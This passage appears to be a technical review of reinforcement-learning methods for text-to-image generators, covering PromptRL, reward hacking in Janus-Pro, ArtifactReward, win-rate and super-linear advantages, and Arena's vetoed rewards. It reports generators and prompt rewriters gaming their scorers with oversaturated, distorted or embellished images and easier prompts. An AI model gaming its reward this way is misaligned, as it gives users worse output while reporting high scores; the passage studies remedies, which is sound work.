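The trained generators may be sensitive to image size as well as wording. Zheng and colleagues trained DiffusionNFT on images 512 pixels wide and reported a GenEval score of 0.98. The PromptRL researchers tested it at 1024 pixels and measured 0.88 with the original wording. If image size is the main reason for the difference, it lowered DiffusionNFT's score almost as much as the paraphrases did.

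Whatever caused the drop, these generators did more than memorise. Even with paraphrased prompts, Flow-GRPO scored 0.81, compared with 0.63 for SD3. *Flow-GRPO* also reports gains on unfamiliar content. After a separate run on 60 types of object, the generator scored 0.90 on 20 types it had not trained on, up from 0.64. After learning to draw two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts and objects differ substantially from GenEval's, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although the score for textures fell slightly. The generator had become better at counting and placing objects, but it may have used these skills less reliably when the wording was unfamiliar.

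### One group, two updates

Each PromptRL training group contains two copies of the original prompt and six new versions written by the rewriter. The generator makes one image from each prompt, starting from different noise, and a scorer rates all eight images. PromptRL then computes the advantage as in GRPO, using the mean and standard deviation of all eight scores.

Both models learn from these advantages, but each makes its own update:

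rewriter: sum over the 6 rewrites of [ A × ∇ log π_rewriter(new prompt | original prompt) ]

generator: sum over all 8 images of [ A × ∇ log π_generator(image | its prompt) ]

The rewriter learns which wordings lead to high rewards, and the generator learns to generate better images from all the wordings in the group, including the original. No gradient passes from the generator to the rewriter. Each model has its own KL penalty, and the rewriter also gets a reward for using the right output format.

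Suppose the scorer gives 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one. If the image from one of the two original prompts is wrong and the other seven images are correct, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct image gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The rewriter receives +0.38 for each of its six prompts, and the generator receives all eight advantages.

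Because the two models share a score, training can penalise one for the other's mistake. If the rewriter produces a clear prompt but the generator draws the wrong number of objects, training penalises the prompt as well as the image. SCOPE reduces this problem by using the same starting noise for the whole group. PromptRL varies the noise within a group, which gives the generator more variety but makes it harder to tell whether a high score came from a good prompt or favourable noise. Both kinds of error should average out over many groups.

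The original prompts also act as a check on the rewriter. If they work better than the rewrites, they raise the group's average and the rewrites get negative advantages. But this check depends on the reward. The published pseudocode scores each image against its own prompt, so a rewriter could earn rewards by writing prompts that are easier to satisfy. This doesn't work if the scorer looks for the objects or lettering in the original request, as GenEval's does. PickScore compares the image with a text, so the problem could remain if that text is the rewrite.

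PromptRL can also train on several rewards at once without adding them together. Each training prompt has a tag that selects one scorer: GenEval's for arrangements of objects, a text reader for lettering, or PickScore for general appeal. This avoids having to choose how heavily to weight a correct count against PickScore, as a weighted sum would require. However, the reward for a counting prompt does not penalize ugly pictures.

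One model trained this way scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 for lettering and 23.94 on PickScore. Three separately trained models scored 0.97, 0.98 and 24.05 respectively. The advantage of the combined run is that it produces one model instead of three. It doesn't save computing, since it used about 500,000 images, compared with 380,000 for the three separate runs together.

### Why two copies of the original prompt

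The researchers varied how many of the eight prompts were originals, then tested the generator with plain GenEval prompts and no rewriter.

| Original prompts in each group | Counting | Position | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

With no original prompts, the generator trains only on the rewriter's wording and does much worse on plain prompts than with two. This is better evidence of prompt overfitting than the paraphrase test because the plain prompts are the original requests, so no rewriter can have changed their meaning. Both runs used the same generator and the same test, so the difference of 0.11 must come from how they trained.

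Keeping one original prompt was worse than keeping none. The researchers explain that the rewriter soon finds wordings that work better than the original, so the original's image almost always scores below the group's average. Training then keeps pushing the generator away from whatever it draws for a plain prompt, without showing it a better image for that prompt. With no originals, training doesn't push the generator away from those images, and some of what it learns from the rewrites carries over to plain prompts.

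If there are two originals, one may succeed and the other fail. In the example above, the successful one gets +0.38 and the failed one −2.65, so the generator learns which of its two images from the plain prompt was better.

This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Two originals can also fail together, and then both get negative advantages. A single original can get a positive advantage when it succeeds and some of the rewrites fail. In theory, an advantage that is always too low only makes the updates noisier. It doesn't change their average direction, because it pushes the generator away from good and bad images alike. Extra noise could be harmful when each group has just one sample, but it isn't obvious why a second sample would raise the position score from 0.37 to 0.93. The table gives one figure per setting, so part of the gap may also be variation between training runs.

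### What joint training added

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev without a rewriter on twice as many images to test whether more training would produce the same improvement. Each column in the table shows results for models trained on that column's reward.

| Training | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator alone, twice as many images | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| PromptRL, plain prompts at test time | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
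| PromptRL, rewritten prompts at test time | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

Training the generator accounts for most of the improvement on GenEval. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 before training, and the best rewriters for a frozen FLUX.1-dev raised it to 0.76 (RePrompt) and 0.84 (SCOPE). For users who don't use a rewriter, joint training was only one point better than training the generator alone for longer, though it was four points better on lettering.

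PromptRL's clearest benefit is efficiency. It used about half as many images as Flow-GRPO to reach the GenEval score at which Flow-GRPO levelled off. Its full GenEval run used 200,000 images and eight H100 GPUs. The rewriter adds some computation, but it is a quarter of the generator's size.

A GenEval score of 0.94 without rewriting isn't unusual for a generator trained on GenEval's reward. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) lists 0.95 for DiffusionNFT and 0.96 for its own method, both starting from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a rewriter. Differences this small are also weak evidence of which generator makes more accurate pictures. When Ghosh and colleagues introduced GenEval, it agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and Kamath and colleagues found larger errors on newer generators. As with SCOPE, the same scorer produced both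 the training reward and the test result.

Results on other scorers were mixed. The version trained on PickScore beat Qwen-Image on PickScore (24.05 to 23.05) and HPS (32.03 to 30.40), but it scored lower on UnifiedReward, a more general image scorer (3.44 to 3.53).

### Editing images

The researchers also applied PromptRL to the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext. The rewriter receives the picture along with the instruction, so it can turn a vague instruction into one that names what is in the picture. They trained on 10,000 examples and used EditReward, a model that rates edits, for both the training reward and the evaluation.

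Training on only 60,000 generated images raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.43 with the rewriter and to 1.36 without it. The largest gain was in removing objects, from 0.55 to 1.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 1.37, and ReasonEdit-Think, an editor that needed detailed annotations and several stages of training, scored 1.44.

When an untrained Qwen2.5-VL rewrote the instructions for the original editor, the score fell from 1.19 to 1.01. For changes to an object's attributes, such as its colour, it fell from 1.15 to 0.48. A general vision-language model that has had no feedback on the resulting edits can therefore make them worse. The published comparison doesn't show whether training only the rewriter would have prevented this.

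### Working with an unfamiliar partner

PromptRL's rewriter also helped generators it had not trained with. It raised SANA's GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.70 and SD3's from 0.58 to 0.77. Rewriters trained for these generators reached 0.76 and 0.83.

The trained generator was less adaptable. When the researchers replaced its rewriter with Qwen-3, a language model that had not taken part in the training, its GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, below the 0.94 it scored with plain prompts. This is the closest they came to testing robustness to an unfamiliar rewriter. They attribute the drop to co-adaptation, meaning the generator had partly specialised in its original rewriter's style.

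An ICML summary of *PromptRL* describes the method as more robust to different phrasings. The generator works well with both plain prompts and its own rewriter's prompts, but it was trained on both. Training with a rewriter doesn't guarantee a wide range of phrasings, because the rewriter learns to favour the wordings that earn the most reward. The researchers suggest training with several language models as a possible solution.

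The drop from 0.94 to 0.88 is smaller than the 0.11 that Flow-GRPO lost on paraphrased prompts, but the figures aren't comparable unless the same language model wrote both sets of prompts. Qwen-3 may also have changed what some prompts asked for. Testing PromptRL's generator and a FLUX.1-dev model trained without a rewriter on the same checked paraphrases would show whether joint training reduces prompt overfitting.

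Until then, a developer who uses this generator with another rewriter would do well to leave clear prompts unchanged. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on another image generator, recommends rewriting a prompt only when the user's intent is unclear, so that the result is never worse than with the original prompt. It warns that many rewriters add redundant or invented details. Qwen-3 did not meet that standard here, since the score would have been six points higher with no rewriter.

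## What Janus-Pro learned to exploit under four rewards

PromptRL can train on an object detector's score for one prompt and a preference reward for another. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of such scorers separately by training the same generator on the same prompts with four different rewards. Two kinds of reward changed the look of the images in different ways, but distorted and duplicated objects appeared under all four.

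The generator was Janus-Pro, a vision-language model that can also make images. It builds an image patch by patch, choosing each patch from a fixed set of codes, much as a language model chooses words. Each choice has a probability, so reinforcement learning can use the choices directly, without the extra noise that a flow generator needs. Hong and colleagues ran most of the experiments on a 1-billion-parameter version and repeated them on a 7-billion-parameter one.

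### Four rewards and eight measures

The first reward was the preference scorer HPS. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any object name as text and so isn't limited to the 80 object types in COCO. The third, ORM (output reward model), is a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer whether an image matches its prompt, and its score is the probability of "yes". The fourth reward combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

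Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight metrics throughout. HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor measure appeal, and DeQA measures visible distortion. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure agreement with the prompt, while UnifiedReward covers both image quality and agreement with the prompt. Each run's reward left out at least six of these metrics.

With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the measures of composition and prompt agreement fell. The images had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Soon after step 1,200, the measures began to collapse.

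Grounding DINO and ORM had nearly the opposite effect. Each raised its own score, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. The images became plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which made the objects easy for a detector to find. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

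The distortions were more serious than the changes in style. Sample images include bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. These images got high scores from three quite different kinds of scorer, whereas the numbers written in DDPO's images fooled one captioner.

### The test on 202 pairs

To test whether scorers detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair were made from the same prompt, but people had judged one clean and the other visibly flawed. A scorer received 1 point if it scored the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scored the flawed image higher. Its accuracy is the average over all pairs, so guessing would give about 50%.

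| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA are within this range. The aesthetic predictor is slightly below it, which suggests that it tends to score the flawed image higher.

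Counting a tie as half a point hides an important difference between HPS and the detector. Grounding DINO's accuracy is (46 + 143/2) / 202, or 58%, only five points above HPS. But when its scores for the two images differed, the clean one scored higher 78% of the time. Its main weakness is that it usually scores both images the same, because a detector can recognise a tennis racket with a bent frame or a person with three arms and doesn't add points for a well-formed one.

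If a clean and a flawed image get the same reward during training, a method such as GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it doesn't discourage the flaw. HPS always scores the two differently, but it gives the flawed image the higher score almost as often as the clean one.

One pair of images shows how large the errors can be. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM also scored the flawed image higher, 1.0 to 0.60, and Grounding DINO gave both images 0.9.

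### A reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic flaws. They kept the model's weights fixed and improved only its instruction, using about 200 generated images labelled as clean or flawed.

The first instruction was a short question about whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. A program tried it on the labelled images and collected the mistakes. A language model then analysed samples of these mistakes and wrote revised instructions. The program kept the versions that gave the highest probability to the correct labels and repeated the cycle. One resulting instruction was to look for irregular lighting, blending errors and badly placed objects, but to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

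The reward is the probability of "no", adjusted so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. For the handbag pair, ArtifactReward was 0.79 for the clean image and 0.44 for the flawed one.

The 80% accuracy may be too high. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the 200 or so images used to improve the instruction. If the two sets overlap, the result partly measures how well the instruction fits images it was tuned on, an advantage the other scorers did not have. The comparison also leaves out the original short question, so it doesn't show how much the tuning helped.

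### Effects on realism

The benchmark results are better evidence that ArtifactReward is useful, because they come from other judges. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, GPT-4o rated the images for realism, looks and consistency with the prompt. The table shows the results for the smaller Janus-Pro, which scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for looks before training.

| Reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Looks | Looks with ArtifactReward |
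| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic score only when the reward included HPS, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour.

The table also complicates their account of reward hacking. All four original rewards made the smaller model's images more realistic than before training, according to GPT-4o. On EvalAlign, another automatic benchmark, the score for faithfulness to reality barely changed, from 0.76 before training to between 0.76 and 0.78 after. With ArtifactReward, it rose to between 0.88 and 0.93. So for this model there is good evidence that the original rewards failed to remove distortions, but less evidence that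 training caused them.

Training with HPS harmed the larger model more clearly, lowering its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.43 to 0.42. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66, but consistency reached only 0.43, slightly below its value before training. ArtifactReward doesn't measure whether an image matches the prompt, so it can't directly correct one that shows the wrong thing.

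Hong and colleagues did not test how ArtifactReward holds up under long optimisation. They always combined it with another reward, and they report no run that continued until ArtifactReward began to fail. A generator trained hard on ArtifactReward could learn to draw very simple scenes, which contain little that can be distorted. The other reward should discourage this, but it could also outweigh ArtifactReward when an image is attractive but flawed. Using ArtifactReward as a veto would prevent that. People did not rate the trained models' images, so the evidence for the improvement comes entirely from automatic evaluation.

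### Averaging several scorers

Combining rewards is an obvious way to make them harder to exploit. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, had already tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, and Hong and colleagues took their training prompts from that work. T2I-R1 has the model write a plan of the scene before drawing it, and GRPO trains both steps. The reward is a plain average:

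R = (HPS + detector score + question score) / 3

The detector score depends on the prompt. If the prompt specifies a number, the score is the share of objects whose count is correct. If it specifies a position, the score is

0.6 × position score + 0.4 × share of objects found

For other prompts, it is the share of objects found. The question score comes from GIT, an older vision-language model. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", the program gives GIT the questions "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?" and averages the probabilities of "yes".

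Eight graduate students ranked images from four versions of the model by visual appeal. The best image in each comparison earned 3 points and the worst 0. The model trained with all three scorers averaged 2.06, and the one trained with HPS and the detector averaged 1.94. The model trained only on GIT's answers averaged 0.22, so the students usually put it last. Yet it scored about the same as the three-scorer model on T2I-CompBench, with 0.817 compared with 0.813 for colours and 0.405 compared with 0.399 for complex prompts.

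Adding more scorers does not always help. Adding ORM as a fourth scorer lowered the T2I-CompBench score for positions from 0.34 to 0.28, so Jiang and colleagues left it out. Hong and colleagues, however, list it as part of the T2I-R1 reward. Averaging scores also can't correct a mistake that all the scorers make. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the T2I-R1 reward, the larger model's realism rose from 0.59 to 0.65, which suggests that the original combination had missed many flaws.

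### Following the scorer's gradient

The training method may also explain reward hacking. ReFL, introduced with ImageReward, and DRaFT use differentiable scorers and pass the score's gradient back to the generator's weights, rather than using only the score's value. One version of DRaFT does this only for the last few denoising steps to save memory.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues show that a generator can learn to exploit a scorer without access to its gradients. They trained Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning, and using HPS as the reward still led to oversaturated images. They also cite an earlier, plausible hypothesis that gradient-based methods are easier to hack because they give the generator direct information about the scorer's weak points.

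According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning. This makes a fair comparison difficult, because after the same number of steps DRaFT could have done more damage even if both methods cause equal damage at a given reward. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to train the same generator separately with each method, using the same scorer, and have people compare the images at equal scores.

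*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, reports a generator that lost its variety and kept producing a similar high-reward image. It attributes this to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves instead that this collapse follows from maximising the expected reward, however good the scorer is. For example, if a generator can draw two excellent pictures of six turtles, and an accurate scorer gives them 0.90 and 0.91, it maximises expected reward by always drawing the second.

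The disagreement is partly about the term "reward hacking", which the 2024 paper defines as producing only a small subset of images. By that definition, a generator that always drew the second turtle picture would be hacking, even though the user would still get an excellent picture. A better scorer could prevent bent rackets but not this loss of variety.

### Replacing scores with win rates

*Pref-GRPO* attributes reward hacking to tiny score differences that GRPO magnifies when it divides by the standard deviation. In training runs with FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2 led to severe oversaturation from about step 160, while UnifiedReward gradually made the images unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores also varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits this explanation.

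The remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

win rate = comparisons won / (number of images − 1)

In a group of four, an image that beats two of the other three scores 0.67. UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that takes both images as input together, makes the comparisons. With eight images per prompt, the comparisons increased scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

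A control experiment kept the original UnifiedReward scores and only converted them to win rates. This alone made the drift towards dark images much weaker, but most of the benchmark improvement came from switching the judge to UnifiedReward-Think. On UniGenBench, training on raw scores gave 63.6, win rates from those scores gave 64.3, and win rates from UnifiedReward-Think gave 69.5.

The control also casts doubt on the explanation. If four images score 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. GRPO then computes advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as it would from the raw scores. So converting scores to win rates doesn't stop tiny differences from having a large effect.

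Using win rates does limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, an image with an unusually high score can get an advantage of up to 2.65 under ordinary GRPO. With win rates and no ties, the best image gets 1.53. An image that exploits a weakness in the scorer may be such an outlier, which could explain why the darkening slowed.

### Giving large differences more weight

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, from May 2026, accepts the diagnosis in *Pref-GRPO* but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. Where win rates discard the size of a difference, this method, SLAS, exaggerates it. Let d be an image's score minus the group's average. The advantage is

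A = sign(d) × |d|^(1 + γ)

where γ is a positive constant. SLAS then divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, so groups with small differences no longer get the same advantages as groups with large ones.

If a second group scored 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39, GRPO would give it the same advantages as the four scores above. Without the division, the second group's advantages are 10 times as large as the first group's, and with γ = 1 they are 100 times as large. The assumption is that a large difference is more likely to reflect a real improvement than a small one.

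The researchers compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators, using a mixture of HPS and CLIP as the reward. DanceGRPO lowered FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54. SLAS raised it to 0.67, although the counting score fell from 0.74 to 0.64. On the long prompts of UniGenBench++, an expanded UniGenBench, both methods lowered the original generator's score of 69.2, SLAS to 68.3 and DanceGRPO to 65.7. The researchers suspect that their training prompts were too short.

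Grounding DINO gave the clean and flawed images in most pairs exactly the same score, so magnifying tiny differences can't explain all of Hong and colleagues' results either. Neither win rates from its scores nor SLAS would have trained Janus-Pro to avoid those flaws.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, also published in May, point to a different problem. Prompts differ in how high a good image can score. A faithful picture of a plain grey wall may never get a high aesthetic score, and training that keeps pushing the score up will eventually add something other than a wall. They write the usual loss as

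loss = C − weighted sum of the rewards

and blame the constant C, which sets the same target for every prompt. The value of C can't matter in itself, because changing a constant doesn't affect the gradient. But their broader point holds, since this loss keeps pushing every score upwards and has no stopping point.

Their method gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and four scorers rate them. An image is on the Pareto frontier if no other image is at least as good on every score and better on one. For example, if two scorers give three images (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4), only the first two are on the frontier.

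During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to points on the frontier to minimize the total squared distance. The loss is based on this distance, so the training signal weakens as an image's scores approach their target. Like DRaFT, the method uses the scorers' gradients.

It also removes scorers that begin to fail. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares new images with examples of the flaws each scorer typically causes. At step 200 it found oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, which suggested that HPS was responsible. The method then dropped HPS and returned to an earlier saved model. Once only the more reliable scorers remained, it began to update the targets with better images found during training.

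Ba and colleagues classify scorers as strong or weak by how well they predict human choices. CLIP predicted 60% of the choices and HPS 73%, while two newer scorers, ICT and HP, each predicted 88%. However, ICT and HP come from earlier work by some of the same researchers, as does one of the two datasets in this test.

Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to those from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo 76% of the time, to those from a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from a generator trained only on HP 61% of the time. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a good scorer, and the rest from the frontier and other changes.

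### Comparing the remedies

HPS produced oversaturated colours in Janus-Pro, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The first two were trained with reinforcement learning and the third with the scorer's gradients, so HPS is the most likely source of the oversaturation, though the training method may affect how soon it appears. Hong and colleagues, Ba and colleagues, and *Pref-GRPO* all report that adding more scorers to a sum helps only partly. In *Pref-GRPO*, for example, combining HPSv2 with CLIP reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it.

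The remedies differ most when a scorer is badly wrong. In the handbag example, HPS scored the flawed image 0.063 higher than the clean one, an error about nine times as large as its error on another published pair, showing shoes and a chair. If both errors occurred during training, SLAS with γ = 1 would give the larger one roughly 81 times the weight of the smaller. Win rates computed from HPS would count each error as one lost comparison. Ba and colleagues' method would keep using HPS until GPT-4o detected visible damage. Of the four, only ArtifactReward scores the flaw directly, and it would score the clean handbag higher.

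These approaches can be combined. *Pref-GRPO*'s judge could be instructed to look for distorted objects, and Ba and colleagues could add ArtifactReward to the scores that define their frontier. The published results don't show which remedy is best, because the studies used different generators, prompts and rewards. A direct comparison would train the same generator on HPS once with each remedy, then have people count the distorted objects after equal amounts of training.

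## Arena's recipe: human votes, checklists and vetoes

Most evidence for remedies for reward hacking comes from automatic judges or small groups of volunteers. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also tested their generators on the public in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work for Arena, whose website shows people two images from unnamed generators and asks them to vote for the better one. Their reward combines a preference model trained on such votes with checklists for each prompt and detectors for known exploits. They used it to train two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4.

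### Preference rewards on their own

Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, using PickScore in one run and Arena's own preference model in another. In both runs the reward kept rising, but measured image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained generator's images with the original generator's on 1,000 Arena prompts kept out of training. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and a split decision counted as half a win. They tested five saved versions from each run. With Arena's preference model, the best version won 50.65% of the time, so it was no better than the original. With PickScore, the best version won 46.1%. On faithfulness to the prompt, both runs were below 50% and got worse as training continued, although the run with Arena's model kept the images at least as attractive as before.

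With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the results were 41.7% for Arena's model and 51.7% for PickScore. The two judges' results differ on which reward did more harm, but neither set shows a clear improvement.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) had seen the same trade-off in an older generator. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference scorer HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its score on a checklist of requested content by about 14%.

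### The parts of the reward

Arena's preference model is a version of the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B that gives an image a single score. It was trained on about 5 million votes, collected between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. During training, the researchers randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and colour and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on these superficial features. The changes were only about 5% in either direction, so the model could still have learned to favour strong colours.

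A content checklist measures whether the image has what the prompt asks for. Gemini 3 Pro split 10,000 training prompts into 182,230 yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions are whether there is a cat, whether it is red, whether there is a chair, whether it is blue, and whether the cat is sitting on it. Qwen3.6-27B answers them from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. As in DSG, some questions depend on others. If the image shows a red dog on a blue chair, the questions about the cat's colour and position count as failed because there is no cat, and the score is 2/5. Without this rule, the judge could mistakenly count the dog's colour and position, and the score would be 4/5.

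The choice of judge matters. *Arena-T2I Hard*, which introduced this checklist, compared several judges' answers to 1,810 questions with a person's. Qwen3.5-27B, a predecessor of the judge used here, was right 91.9% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B recognised only about half of the failures, so a generator trained on its answers would have had many mistakes to exploit.

A generator can also raise its content score by adding things that make the requested objects easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and requested content also put a solid toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a checklist for unwanted additions, with questions such as whether the background is plain and whether the image has no prominent objects that the prompt didn't mention.

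This checklist affects the reward only for strict prompts, which made up 3,140 of the 10,000. A language model labelled "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" as strict and "cat in red moccasins" as open to embellishment. When the researchers applied the checklist to every prompt, the generator removed harmless details too, and in one example it left a blank white background. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand to check the language model's labels. They agreed with it on 89.5% of the prompts, but disagreed on 20 of the 120 it had called strict.

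After training the generator with these three parts, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, much as DDPO's generator had, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector checks every image for misspelled, meaningless or needlessly repeated text. The style detector runs only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography, and it compares the image with one from the original generator because it is hard to tell from a single image whether a drawing has become too realistic.

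### How the veto works

The scores have different scales, so the program subtracts each score's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. Let p be the result for preference, f for requested content and u for the absence of unwanted additions. The reward is

R = p − v × max(p, 0) + f + g × u

where v is 1 if a detector flags the image and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise.

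If a flagged image has a preference score of +1.2, the formula subtracts 1.2, so the preference model contributes nothing to its reward. If the score is −0.5, max(−0.5, 0) is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing and the −0.5 stays in the reward.

The detectors can cancel positive preference reward, but they never add any. If passing them earned a bonus, the generator could make up for a poor picture by avoiding text and photographic detail, and the detectors would become new targets to exploit. The veto still helps clean images indirectly, because training compares the images in a group. But if two images are otherwise equal, the veto can move a clean one ahead of a flagged one only if the clean image's preference score is above average.

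The veto also doesn't always prevent training from reinforcing a flagged image. A flagged image with a preference score of +1.2 and a content score of +0.9 gets 0.9 instead of 2.1. If 0.9 is above the group's average, training will reinforce the image, including its garbled text.

### Learning from good and bad images

The training method is DiffusionNFT, whose generator lost accuracy when PromptRL's researchers paraphrased its prompts. It turns each reward into a weight w between 0 and 1:

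A = (R − group mean) / batch standard deviation

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip( A / 5, −1, 1 )

An image with an average reward gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation better gets 0.6. As in AWM, the network's target is the velocity from the finished image to fresh noise. With the settings that Ban and colleagues used, the loss is

w × ‖ v − target ‖² + (1 − w) × ‖ (2 × v_old − v) − target ‖²

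where v is the new prediction and v_old is the prediction of the version that made the image. The expression 2 × v_old − v mirrors the new prediction around the old one.

Suppose that for one number in the image the old prediction is 0.8 and the target is 1.0. With a weight of 0.6, the loss is smallest at 0.84, so training moves the prediction towards the target and makes similar images more likely. With a weight of 0.4, the loss is smallest at 0.76, further from the target, and with 0.5 the prediction stays at 0.8. Unlike AWM's loss, this one has a minimum even for a bad image, which limits how far that image can push the prediction.

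Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost immediately without the second half of the loss. The complete method was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in their comparisons, partly because it can make its training images with any sampling method and doesn't need to add randomness at each step.

### Averaging two trained models

Ban and colleagues kept the generator's original weights fixed and trained a set of changes to add to them, a technique called LoRA. They trained FLUX.2-dev once without the detectors and once with them, then averaged the two sets of changes:

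final change = ½ × change without detectors + ½ × change with detectors

Averaging the two models requires no further training, and it can help because they tend to fail on different prompts. According to Gemini, the model trained without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the model trained with detectors clearly lost on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. The averaged model won 56.0% of the time on prompts that only the model without detectors had lost, and 39.7% of the time on prompts that only the model with detectors had lost.

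### Blind votes from Arena users

The researchers then put the trained generators on Arena's public leaderboard, where voters compared them with other companies' generators without knowing which was which.

| Generator | Score before training | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 |

On the usual Elo scale, FLUX.2-dev's gain of 69 points means people would choose the trained version over the original about 60% of the time, while Ideogram-4's gain of about 20 points corresponds to 53%. The trained Ideogram-4 scored higher than any other open generator on the leaderboard in early September 2026, but Google's Nano Banana 2 was well ahead at 1,261.

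If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, FLUX.2-dev gained between 50 and 88 points, and Ideogram-4 between about 6 and 33. FLUX.2-dev's improvement is therefore clear, while Ideogram-4's is probably real but could be tiny. The FLUX.2-dev comparison is also more reliable because the researchers ran both versions with the same settings, whereas Ideogram-4's starting score seems to come from the version already on the leaderboard.

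The FLUX.2-dev model trained without detectors scored 1,190. The averaged model's 12-point lead is smaller than its margin of error, so it is unclear from the votes whether the detectors and the averaging helped.

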